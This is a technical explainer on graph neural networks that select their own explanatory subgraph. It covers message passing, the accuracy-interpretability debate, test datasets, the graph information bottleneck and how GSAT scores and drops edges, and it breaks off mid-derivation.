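# Accuracy and interpretability in graph neural networks that select their own explanatory subgraph

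## Graph neural networks, explanatory subgraphs and the expected loss of accuracy

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers describing each node. In a molecule, the standard example, the atoms are nodes, the chemical bonds are edges, and the numbers describe properties of each atom, such as its element. Researchers in chemistry, physics and biology use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules and other objects that can be represented as graphs, and they often want to know what a prediction is based on. A prediction that a molecule is toxic is much more useful to a chemist who also knows which group of atoms is responsible, because that suggests the next experiment.

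Some GNNs are designed to explain their own predictions. One component selects part of the input graph, called a subgraph, and a second component makes the prediction from that part alone. The subgraph then serves as the explanation. Designers have long worried that such a model will predict less accurately than one that uses the whole graph. A less obvious worry is that the prediction may depend on something other than the subgraph shown.

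### How a GNN classifies a molecule

The task is graph classification. A model trains on many graphs, each with a label such as "soluble" or "insoluble", and has to learn to label graphs outside the training set.

Nearly all GNNs do this by message passing, a scheme general enough that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) could describe at least eight earlier models in its terms. The model keeps a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each node. At the start this is simply the node's own description. In each round the model merges the vectors of a node's neighbours into one and combines the result with the node's own vector. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, round $k$ is

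$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $k$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE is typically a simple operation such as a sum or an average. COMBINE is typically a small neural network whose weights the training adjusts.

The oxygen atom in ethanol has one carbon and one hydrogen as neighbours. After one round its vector reflects both neighbours, which is enough to mark it as part of a hydroxy group (−OH). After two rounds the vector also reflects the other atoms bonded to the carbon, and after $k$ rounds it depends on everything within $k$ bonds. Pooling, which Xu and colleagues call readout, then combines all the node vectors into a single vector for the molecule, for instance by adding them, and a last small network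 maps that vector to a label.

Experiments on interpretable GNNs repeatedly use two architectures as the backbone, the ordinary GNN inside the interpretable model. GIN, the graph isomorphism network of Xu and colleagues, adds the vectors of neighbouring nodes. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues, 2020) introduced PNA, which uses the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of those vectors together.

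The difference matters because merging loses information. Taking an average or a maximum gives the same result for an atom with two identical neighbours as for an atom with four of them, but a sum gives different results. Xu and colleagues proved that GIN can distinguish any two graphs that the classical Weisfeiler-Lehman test can, and that no message-passing GNN of this kind can do better. Their proof assumes that the node descriptions come from a countable set. For continuous numbers, Corso and colleagues showed that distinguishing every possible collection of $n$ neighbours takes at least $n$ different ways of merging, so they use several. The plain sum is still the routine choice, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

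### Opaque models, explainers and models that select

A GNN trained only to predict a molecule's label does not show which bonds mattered to the prediction. Message passing combines each atom's features with those of its neighbors, and pooling then combines the features of all the atoms into a single vector, which the model uses to predict the label.

One remedy is to apply a second method, called a post-hoc explainer, to the trained model without changing it. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, sort these methods into families, of which perturbation is the easiest to picture. A perturbation explainer masks some edges or nodes, feeds the masked graph to the trained GNN, compares the new prediction with the original one, and adjusts the mask until a small visible part of the graph reproduces the original prediction. The GNN keeps all its accuracy,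 but the explanation comes from a separate procedure and can be wrong about what the GNN computed.

The other remedy is to build the selection into the model, so that it has the form

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Here $e$ is the selector, which maps the input graph $G$ to a subgraph, and $g$ is the predictor, which maps that subgraph to a label. Both are GNNs. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) give definitions with the same structure but different letters. In practice the selector scores each edge, and the subgraph keeps either the edges that pass a threshold or a fixed quota of the top-scoring edges. If the task is to predict solubility, a good selector would pick out the hydroxy group in ethanol, and the predictor would return "soluble" from that group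 alone.

Names for such models vary. Yuan and colleagues call a model "interpretable" if it provides its own explanation and "explainable" if it remains a black box that a post-hoc method might explain. Azzolin and colleagues call the first kind "self-explainable", and Chen and colleagues call it "XGNN".

In the formula, the predictor receives only the subgraph, which is the only reason to treat the subgraph as an explanation. The selector, however, receives all of $G$, and nothing in the formula prevents it from inferring the label itself and then passing on an irrelevant edge that encodes it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that many models of this kind can reach the lowest possible error with explanations unrelated to how they infer the label.

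Graph attention networks already learn a weight for every edge, which sets how much a neighbour's vector counts in the merge. Using the most heavily weighted edges as the explanation would take less computation, but *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why this works badly. Each layer has its own set of weights, and there is no evident way to combine them into one score per edge. The weights are also not specific to any given node, so they cannot explain the prediction for that node.

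Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, add a more general objection from research on language models, where extensive evaluations found that attention does not reliably put more weight on the features that dominate the output. Their model, GSAT (graph stochastic attention), still uses edge weights but learns only one per edge and drops edges at random during training.

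### Where the fear of a trade-off came from

When Miao and colleagues published GSAT, most work on interpreting GNNs was post-hoc. They reported that researchers had seldom tried building interpretability into the model itself because attention had a poor record and because doing so was thought to often reduce accuracy, which practitioners might not accept.

They cite a survey by Du, Liu and Hu (2018) for that belief. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a trade-off in which an inherently interpretable model gives an undistorted explanation but may lose some predictive performance, while a post-hoc explanation leaves performance intact but is only approximate. The survey covers machine learning in general, and its examples of constrained models include sparse classifiers and pruned decision trees. The expectation in graph learning was therefore a reasonable extrapolation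 from other kinds of model, not a finding about GNNs. It was also widespread, and *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes many practitioners as reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes and as preferring to construct explanations after the fact.

Models that select their own explanatory subgraph are expected to lose accuracy because requiring interpretability shrinks the set of models to choose from. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes a trade-off as arising when none of the accurate models is interpretable. A model that selects a subgraph $e(G)$ and predicts the label as $g(e(G))$ is still a function of $G$, so an opaque model with enough capacity and unlimited data can do at least as well on graphs of the same kind. The selecting model may do worse if the label depends on information outside the subgraph, because its predictor has no direct access to that information.

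Work on models that select input features, which are to tabular data what edges are to graphs, supports this. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) notes that selecting fewer features makes an explanation easier to read but is likely to reduce accuracy on real data. It assumed some loss in its own experiments on real data sets and limited it by choosing the most interpretable setting whose accuracy stayed within 5% of that of a model trained on every feature.

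However, this argument assumes unlimited training data, which no real model has. A large opaque model can fit accidental patterns in its training set, and a selector that removes irrelevant edges leaves the predictor fewer such patterns to fit. The restricted model could therefore be more accurate on test graphs that differ from the training graphs. Theory alone does not establish whether selecting a subgraph raises or lowers accuracy.

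The loss of accuracy is the opaque model's score minus the interpretable model's, with the same backbone and the same data. A negative loss means that the interpretable model predicts better. Fixing the backbone is essential because, in the experiments of Miao and colleagues, switching from GIN to PNA sometimes changes the score more than switching from an opaque model to an interpretable one. It also takes care, because versions of a backbone can differ. The published PNA includes scalers, factors that amplify or damp the merged message depending on how many neighbours a node has. Miao and colleagues removed them, reasoning that they are a kind of attention and might conflict with GSAT's own.

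### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known opponent of the idea that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls this idea a myth and argues that decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment should rest on models that are interpretable from the start.

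Part of her case is that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be that model. If an explainer agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and the user cannot tell which ones.

The other part is about accuracy. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but by her account a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. She also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significantly larger gains.

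Evidence from other areas of machine learning supports her view but does not prove it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks. Random forests, the best opaque method in the comparison, beat the main transparent method by less than 5% in accuracy on average. A second study in the same review, on real-world policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and transparency.

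Much of this may not carry over to GNNs. Rudin makes her strongest claim for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a defendant's age. A raw molecule is a list of atoms and bonds, and the GNN has to discover the meaningful features, which are the functional groups. This makes the task more like image recognition, where Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages and claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without a loss of accuracy.

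A subgraph-selection model is also much less interpretable than a three-rule list. Rudin objects to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier, because knowing which part of an image a network uses does not reveal what the network does with it. The same objection applies to a highlighted subgraph. The predictor $g$ is still an ordinary GNN, and we cannot see how it gets from the hydroxy group to "soluble". Her argument supports building the selection into the model, but such a model is still not interpretable in the full sense she means.

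### The test sets and the scores

Much of the evidence on accuracy and explanation comes from a few test sets, which Miao and colleagues describe in detail. For some, the "right" explanation is known because someone generated the graphs around it or because chemistry suggests it.

| Test set | Graphs | Label to predict | Known explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | Artificial: a random base graph with one small pattern (motif) attached | House-shaped motif or five-node cycle | The motif |
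| Mutag | Molecules | Mutagenic or not | The groups −NO₂ and −NH₂ |
| MNIST-75sp | Handwritten digits, each image cut into patches that become nodes | The digit | The patches with nonzero pixels |
| Graph-SST2 | Sentences, with a node for each word | Sentiment | None |
| OGBG-MolHIV | Molecules | Inhibits replication of HIV or not | None |
| Spurious-Motif | Artificial: a base graph with one motif attached | Which of three motifs | The motif |

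Some of these datasets have features that affect how to interpret results. In Mutag, the test graphs are all mutagenic molecules containing −NO₂ or −NH₂, because only those have a marked explanation. A test set with a single class is not useful for measuring classification, so Miao and colleagues use Mutag only to score explanations. Graph-SST2 has a deliberate distribution shift between the training and test data, with more neighbours per node on average in the training graphs.

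Spurious-Motif tests whether a model has learned to rely on the motif in a graph rather than the base. Each graph joins a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. In the training data, each motif appears on one particular base with probability $b$ and on each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. At $b = 1/3$ all bases are equally likely, so the base is uncorrelated with the label, and the correlation strengthens as $b$ increases from there. The experiments use $b$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

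At $b = 0.9$, 90% of houses in the training data sit on a ladder, 5% on a tree and 5% on a wheel. A model that labelled every graph by its base alone would be right 90% of the time in training. On the test data, where motifs and bases are paired at random, it would be right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing among three classes. A test accuracy of 40% on Spurious-Motif is therefore poor and suggests that the model has relied largely on the base.

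The experiments use two scores for prediction, accuracy and ROC AUC. Accuracy is the share of test graphs that receive the correct label. ROC AUC, which Miao and colleagues use for OGBG-MolHIV, applies to tasks with two classes. It is the chance, in percent, that the model scores a randomly chosen positive graph higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. It suits data where one class is rare. If 97 molecules in 100 are inactive, a model that gives every molecule the same score and labels them all inactive has an accuracy of 97% but a ROC AUC of 50.

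Explanation AUC applies the same idea to edges. It is the chance that the selector scores a truly relevant edge above an irrelevant one. Suppose the relevant edges in a graph are the six that form a house motif, and there are 20 other edges. That makes 120 pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant edge, and if the selector ranks 108 of them correctly, the explanation AUC is 90. Because explanation AUC depends only on the ranking, a selector can score 100 while giving every edge a fairly high score, so it doesn't measure how small the displayed subgraph is.

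Miao and colleagues report explanation AUC on four of the six datasets and prediction scores on four, but they report both only for MNIST-75sp and Spurious-Motif. For each dataset of real molecules, they report either how well the model predicts or how well its explanation matches the chemistry, but not both.

Explanation AUC also depends on which atoms people have marked as the explanation. A model might classify the Mutag molecules by a pattern other than −NO₂ and −NH₂, highlight that pattern correctly, and still get a low score. Another might highlight the marked atoms while its prediction depends on something else. Distinguishing these cases requires a test of faithfulness, which compares the explanation with the model's behaviour instead of with the marked atoms.

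## Deciding whether a small subgraph can carry the label

Before training a selector, it is worth checking whether part of the graph could support the prediction. Some labels depend on one small group of atoms, so a model can ignore the rest of the molecule without losing accuracy. If the label depends on the whole graph, either the prediction will be less accurate or the explanation will be worse.

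### Why selection cannot add information

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Entropy, written $H(Y)$, measures the uncertainty about the label $Y$. If $Y$ has two equally common values, its entropy is one bit, and if the graph $G$ fully determines $Y$, then $I(G;Y)$ is also one bit.

A selector computes its subgraph $G_S$ from $G$, sometimes with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with the label. It has no other source of information about $Y$, so

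$$I(G_S;Y) \le I(G;Y)$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal cannot add information to it. The two sides are equal when the rest of the graph provides no further information about the label once we know $G_S$.

A subgraph can lose information about the label without lowering the best achievable accuracy. Suppose that two equally common kinds of molecule are soluble 90% and 70% of the time. A subgraph that fails to distinguish them carries less information about solubility, but the best guess is "soluble" for both kinds, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not the model can tell them apart. Selecting a subgraph can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because a selecting model is still a function of $G$. Any gain over a trained opaque model has to come from limited data, easier optimisation or a distribution shift.

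Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a constraint on learning to explain the effect of limited data. They split a trained model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the permitted class could reach. The estimation error is the trained model's additional error from learning on a finite sample. Narrowing the class never lowers the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error. The standard upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. The benefit of a narrower class therefore fades as the data grow, while any increase in approximation error remains.

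A constraint could make optimisation easier by steering training towards a better model, but it could also make it harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of the second case. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn a certain kind of short logical formula, but learning becomes feasible if the output may be a much longer and less readable formula. Choosing a subgraph is also a search over discrete options, so requiring a model to do it may not make optimisation easier.

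Experimental results are harder to interpret because they compare a selecting model with a particular backbone, not with the best unrestricted predictor. GSAT runs its GNN twice, once to score the edges and once to predict. With the two-layer GIN that Miao and colleagues use, a node's final vector can therefore depend on nodes four steps away, compared with two for the plain backbone. Some of any measured gain could come from this extra reach.

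### A motif and a majority

In a BA-2Motifs graph of 25 nodes, five nodes form the house or cycle that determines the label. A selector that passes those five nodes and their edges to the predictor keeps all the graph's information about the label, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Azzolin and colleagues proved a general version of this in their 2025 paper. Suppose a graph is labelled "yes" whenever it contains a certain pattern. In a "yes" graph, the smallest subgraph that is still labelled "yes" is the pattern itself, and restoring any other part of the graph cannot change the label.

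A negative label is harder to explain with a small subgraph. No small part of a molecule can prove that the molecule lacks a nitro group (−NO₂), because any three atoms outside that part might form one. BA-2Motifs avoids this problem by giving each class its own motif. In BaMS, an artificial data set used in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two of three motifs. A subgraph with two motifs doesn't show whether the graph also contains the third.

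Now suppose a graph has ten nodes, each of type A or type B, and the label is whether most of them are A. A subgraph of six A nodes guarantees a "yes" whatever the other four are, but a subgraph of five doesn't, because the other five might all be B. To guarantee a "yes", the subgraph must include A nodes making up more than half the graph, which means at least 51 in a graph of 100.

Suppose a size limit allows only three nodes, and each node in the graph is equally likely to be A or B. If the selector picks three nodes regardless of type, the best possible predictor is right about 69% of the time. Always answering "no" would be right 62% of the time, and the best predictor using the full graph would be right 100% of the time.

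A selector that reads all ten nodes can make the predictor always right by counting the types, then passing on three A nodes if the answer is "yes" and three B nodes if it is "no". But three A nodes do not show that A is the majority, since a graph with three A nodes and seven B nodes also contains them. Under a tight size limit, the model therefore loses either accuracy or sufficiency, where a sufficient subgraph is one that determines the label by itself.

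Mutual information does not distinguish these cases. Under the counting rule, three nodes of one type carry all the information about the label, because the selector's choice of nodes reveals the label.

Accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Azzolin and colleagues tested models on random graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task was to predict the more frequent colour. GSAT and a plain GIN both reached 99%. This shows that a model can predict a majority well while offering a subgraph as its explanation. It does not show that GSAT used the counting trick, because GSAT had no tight size limit. Azzolin and colleagues also gave a reason to expect poor explanations in this task. They proved that, for an idealised model that always predicts correctly, the training losses of GSAT and several similar models are lowest when the selector returns the smallest subgraph with the right label.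 In the majority task, this is a single node of the more frequent colour, since a graph containing only that node has the same label.

### The graph information bottleneck

A size limit is awkward even when the label does depend on a small group, because groups differ in size. Miao and colleagues point out that the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to −C₁₀H₉, and that several relevant groups may be scattered across one molecule. A limit that suits one molecule will be too large or too small for another. The alternative is to limit information instead of size. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the selection problem with either kind of limit.

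Limiting information leads to the graph information bottleneck, which *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (2020) formulated for subgraphs. The aim is to find the subgraph that achieves

$$\max_{G_S} \; I(G_S;Y) - \beta\, I(G_S;G)$$

The first term rewards information about the label. The second penalizes all the information the subgraph contains about the graph, whether relevant or not, and $\beta$ is the penalty per bit.

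Spurious-Motif shows how the penalty can remove a spurious correlation. At $b = 0.9$, the base alone provides about 1.02 bits of information on the label, roughly two thirds of what the motif provides. Suppose for simplicity that a selection reveals only the type of the motif, the type of the base, or both. At $\beta = 0.1$, the objective then has the following values.

| Selected part | Bits about the label | Bits about the graph | Objective |
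|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Base | 1.02 | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| Motif and base | 1.58 | 2.15 | 1.37 |

Without the penalty, the motif alone would score the same as the motif and base together. With it, the motif alone scores best, but only by 0.06 bits, and training has to detect that difference from a finite sample. Training also has to approximate the mutual information between graphs, which is intractable to compute. *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* describes the objective as notoriously hard to optimise for this reason.

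Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that adjusting $\beta$ does not trade accuracy for a more compact explanation when the input determines the label. In that case, any information a bottleneck carries about the label is also information about the input, so the objective can never exceed $(1-\beta)H(Y)$. An exact copy of the label, however it is encoded, reaches that ceiling for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The motif in the table is such a copy, since its score of 1.43 matches the ceiling of $0.9 \times 1.58$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would lower the motif's score but leave it optimal.

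### GSAT's guarantee and its assumptions

Miao and colleagues use the bottleneck to argue that GSAT can remove spurious correlations. Their Theorem 4.1 supposes that every graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label through

$$Y = f(G_S^*) + \epsilon$$

where $f$ is an invertible function and $\epsilon$ is noise independent of $G$. The conclusion is that $G_S^*$ maximises the bottleneck objective for every $\beta$ from 0 to 1.

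The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus two penalties:

$$(1-\beta)I(G;Y) - (1-\beta)I(G;Y \mid G_S) - \beta I(G;G_S \mid Y)$$

The constant is the same whichever subgraph the selector picks. The penalty $I(G;Y \mid G_S)$ is the information the whole graph adds about the label once the subgraph is known. The penalty $I(G;G_S \mid Y)$ is the information the subgraph gives about the graph once the label is known. Neither penalty can be negative, so a subgraph for which both are zero is optimal.

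Once $G_S^*$ is known, the rest of the graph doesn't help predict the label, because only the noise remains and it is independent of the graph. $I(G;Y \mid G_S^*)$ is therefore zero. For the other penalty, the proof relies on inverting $f$ to recover $G_S^*$ from the label, so the subgraph adds no information once the label is known.

$G_S^*$ is therefore an optimum, but not the only one. Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2026 that a subgraph irrelevant to the task can also be optimal.

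Invertibility is a strong assumption because it requires each label to correspond to exactly one subgraph. In Mutag, −NO₂ and −NH₂ both count as explanations for the label "mutagenic", so you can't tell from the label which group a molecule contains. The paper's motivating example has the same problem, since −OH and −NH₂ both make molecules soluble.

Suppose that in a simplified version of Mutag, half the molecules are mutagenic, half of those contain −NO₂ and the other half −NH₂, and no molecule contains any other nitrogen. The selector returns nothing for the remaining molecules. Selecting the whole group gives one bit about the label and 1.5 bits about the graph, for a score of $1 - 1.5\beta$. Selecting only the nitrogen atom, which both groups contain, gives one bit about each, for a score of $1 - \beta$. The nitrogen atom therefore scores higher at every $\beta$ above zero. The model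 would lose no accuracy by selecting it, but a chemist would see only a nitrogen atom, when the useful answer is a nitro or an amino group.

The proof also fails when labels are noisy, even though the theorem allows for noise. If some labels are wrong, the label no longer determines the subgraph, and $I(G;G_S^* \mid Y)$ is no longer zero. Suppose 10% of the labels in the house-or-cycle task are flipped at random. The motif then carries only 0.53 bits about the label but still one bit about the graph. At $\beta = 0.6$ it scores −0.07, while selecting nothing scores 0. The theorem is therefore false for some values of $\beta$ when labels are noisy, and a small $\beta$ is safer.

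The requirement that the noise be independent of the graph matters most under distribution shift. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes causal subgraphs that are "fully informative" about the label from those that are only "partially informative". In Spurious-Motif, the motif is fully informative. The base depends on the motif, so it adds nothing about the label once we know the motif, and the bottleneck can discard it.

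In partially informative data, the spurious part depends on the label itself. For example, Chen and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels and then correlated the node features with the flipped labels. The features help predict which labels are wrong, so they contain information about the label that the motif lacks. If $\beta$ is low enough, including the features improves the bottleneck objective, and the model will do badly on test data that lacks the correlation. Something similar could happen in drug discovery if chemists made many variants of every compound that tested active, because the molecular frame of those compounds would become common as a result of the label.

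*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) concludes that bottleneck methods cannot generalise under partially informative shifts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' method covers both cases, but only if the causal part varies no more within a class than the spurious part.

### Questions to ask of a task

Knowledge of the task and a few cheap baselines will answer most of these.

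1. Could an expert give the label after seeing only the subgraph? Ask this for each class separately. If one class means only that a pattern is absent, its subgraphs will explain little, however accurate the model is.

2. Does the necessary part grow with the graph? If the label is whether every node has a neighbour, a sufficient subgraph needs an edge at every node, which means at least 50 edges for 100 nodes. A quota that works on small training graphs will then fail on larger ones.

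3. Would a simple count do? A linear model on the summed node features takes minutes to fit. For AIDS, a standard set of molecular graphs, Azzolin and colleagues report that a rule on the number of nodes is enough for a perfect score. Where a count predicts as well as a GNN, a design that displays the rule is a better choice than one that displays a subgraph.

4. How many different groups signal each class? If there are several, check whether they share a fragment, because the selector may highlight only that. If they differ widely in size, avoid a fixed quota.

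5. How did people collect the graphs and the labels? Repeated measurements give an idea of the noise. It also helps to know whether anyone chose which graphs to include after seeing their labels, since that can create the partially informative correlations that a bottleneck keeps.

6. Is there any reason to expect better accuracy? A small training set or a known shift would be one. With plentiful data from the same source as the test set, the most to hope for is no loss, and a large gain over the backbone is a reason to check how well the backbone was tuned.

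## Training a selector with random edge dropping

If a small subgraph is enough to predict the label, a selector must still be trained to find it. The training data contain graphs and labels but don't show which edges matter. Trying every subgraph is impractical, since even 30 edges have about a billion subsets. Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error. But the selector must either keep or delete each edge, and a slight change in a weight usually doesn't change that choice, so there is no gradient to follow.

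The usual workaround is to give each edge or node a score between 0 and 1 that scales what the predictor receives. Designers must then stop all the scores from drifting to 1. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, sort selectors by whether and how they do this. Plain attention models add nothing to the classification loss, while others limit the subgraph's size or information, or test whether it causes the label.

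### Two earlier selectors

IB-subgraph, introduced in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, scores nodes. A GNN computes a vector for each node, and a small network turns that vector into the probability that the node belongs to the subgraph. The model multiplies each node's vector by its probability, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sum. The selector uses no random numbers, so the same graph always gets the same scores.

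The node vectors come from message passing on the whole graph, so the predictor can still use information about nearby atoms that the selector left out.

To limit the information in the subgraph, IB-subgraph has to estimate $I(G_S;G)$. It trains a second network to distinguish matching graph-subgraph pairs from mismatched ones, which is easier the more the subgraph reveals about its graph. This network has its own training loop, which runs before every update of the selector. IB-subgraph also adds a connectivity loss, without which training was unstable. This loss favours subgraphs whose nodes are mostly joined to one another and pushes each node's probability towards 0 or 1.

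The inner loop makes IB-subgraph slow to train. Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on OGBG-MolHIV, compared with about 15 minutes for GSAT. *BrainIB++* (2025), which adapts IB-subgraph to brain data, avoids the second network by computing the estimate directly from the graph and subgraph vectors.

A deterministic selector also tends to choose small subgraphs. Mutual information can be written as

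$$I(G_S;G) = H(G_S) - H(G_S \mid G)$$

and the last term is zero when the graph fixes the subgraph. The only way to reduce the information is then to make the subgraphs less varied. Miao and colleagues argue that this favours small ones, because there are fewer of them to choose from.

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed DIR, which scores each edge by the similarity of the vectors at its two ends. It keeps a fixed share of the edges, choosing those with the highest scores. The share ranged from 25% for Spurious-Motif to 80% for MNIST-75sp and OGBG-MolHIV. Wu and colleagues fixed the share because finding the smallest adequate subgraph is NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm is known.

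DIR trains its selector by recombining parts of different graphs. For example, it might select a house-shaped subgraph from one graph and pair it with the remainder of a second graph, such as a wheel, and then with the remainder of a third, such as a tree. If the selected part determines the label, the prediction should be equally good each time.

In practice DIR combines predictions, not graphs. One classifier predicts from the selected part and another from the remainder, and the model multiplies the first output by a factor between 0 and 1 derived from the second. For each remainder $s$ it computes the loss $R_s$ over a batch of selected parts, and then minimises

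$$\text{mean}_s(R_s) + \lambda\,\text{Var}_s(R_s)$$

The variance term penalises a selection that works with some remainders and fails with others. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on Spurious-Motif by 0.7 to 2.8 points. At test time, DIR predicts from the selected part alone, without the second classifier.

Keeping a fixed share of edges is a problem when test graphs are larger than training graphs. Spurious-Motif training graphs have 35 edges on average, so DIR keeps about nine. The test graphs have 131 on average, so it keeps about 33. A house motif still has only six edges, so at least 27 of the 33 must come from outside the motif.

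IB-subgraph and DIR both did poorly on MNIST-75sp, where the digits vary in size. Miao and colleagues measured an explanation AUC of 51 for IB-subgraph, about the same as guessing, and 32 for DIR, which means it tended to rank the background above the digit. GSAT scored 83 with a GIN backbone.

### How GSAT scores and drops edges

GSAT sets no size limit and uses randomness to limit information. It works in six steps.

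1. A GNN processes the whole graph and computes a vector for each node.
2. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two end nodes and returns a probability $p$ of keeping the edge.
3. The model draws a random weight $\alpha$ for each edge, which is more likely to be high if $p$ is high.
4. The same GNN processes the graph again, this time multiplying each message by the weight of the edge it travels along. Pooling and a last layer then give the label.
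5. Training lowers the prediction error plus a penalty on every $p$ that departs from a default value $r$, usually 0.7.
6. After training, the user ranks the edges by $p$ and takes the top ones as the explanation.

With $r = 0.7$, the penalty pulls every edge's $p$ towards 0.7, at which the edge is dropped 30% of the time. If a dropped edge belongs to a house motif, the predictor may no longer detect the house, and the error rises. Training can prevent this by raising $p$ for that edge. Dropping an irrelevant edge doesn't raise the error, so its $p$ stays near 0.7. The explanation therefore consists of the edges whose removal would raise the error.

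An earlier selector, the GISST model of Lin and colleagues, multiplies each edge's message by the edge's probability, without random sampling. An edge with a probability of 0.3 always passes on 30% of its message, so the later layers can learn to scale it back up. They can't do this with GSAT, because the edge's weight changes from one draw to the next.

Miao and colleagues found it better, for molecules and large graphs, to give each node a probability and multiply the draws of an edge's two end nodes to get the edge's weight. If both nodes have $p = 0.7$, the edge is kept 49% of the time.

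Step 3 still has to provide a gradient, which a strict yes-or-no draw does not. GSAT uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces the draw with a smooth formula. For two outcomes it is

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into that same range, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. For a given $u$, a small increase in $p$ produces a small increase in $\alpha$, so gradient descent can work. The chance that $\alpha$ exceeds one half is exactly $p$.

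The temperature determines how close the weights come to 0 or 1. According to UvA DLC Notebooks' *SGA*, a tutorial on sampling discrete structures, a very low temperature makes the gradients too small for training, and a high one gives weights far from 0 or 1.

Miao and colleagues set $\tau = 1$ for all datasets without tuning it, which gives quite soft draws. By the formula, an edge with $p = 0.7$ gets a weight below 0.1 in only 5% of draws and above 0.9 in 21%, with the other three quarters in between. At $\tau = 0.1$, 91% of draws would be below 0.1 or above 0.9. The term "dropping" therefore fits GSAT only loosely at $\tau = 1$, because it mostly weakens edges by random amounts.

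### From the bottleneck to a loss

GSAT's loss comes from the graph information bottleneck, written here as something to minimise:

$$-I(G_S;Y) + \beta I(G_S;G)$$

Neither term can be computed in practice, so Miao and colleagues replace each with a bound. Both bounds use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which measures how far a probability distribution $P$ is from another distribution $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

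The first term depends on $P(Y \mid G_S)$, the true probability of each label given the subgraph. The predictor supplies an estimate of it, $P_\theta(Y \mid G_S)$, where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights. Substituting the estimate gives

$$I(G_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}[\log P_\theta(Y \mid G_S)] + H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(P(Y \mid G_S)\,\|\,P_\theta(Y \mid G_S)\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data and the random draws. The last term can't be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound. $H(Y)$ does not depend on the model. Maximising what remains is the same as minimising the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

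The second term depends on $P(G_S)$, the probability of a given subgraph across the whole population of graphs. Nobody knows this distribution either, so the derivation substitutes a chosen one, $Q(G_S)$:

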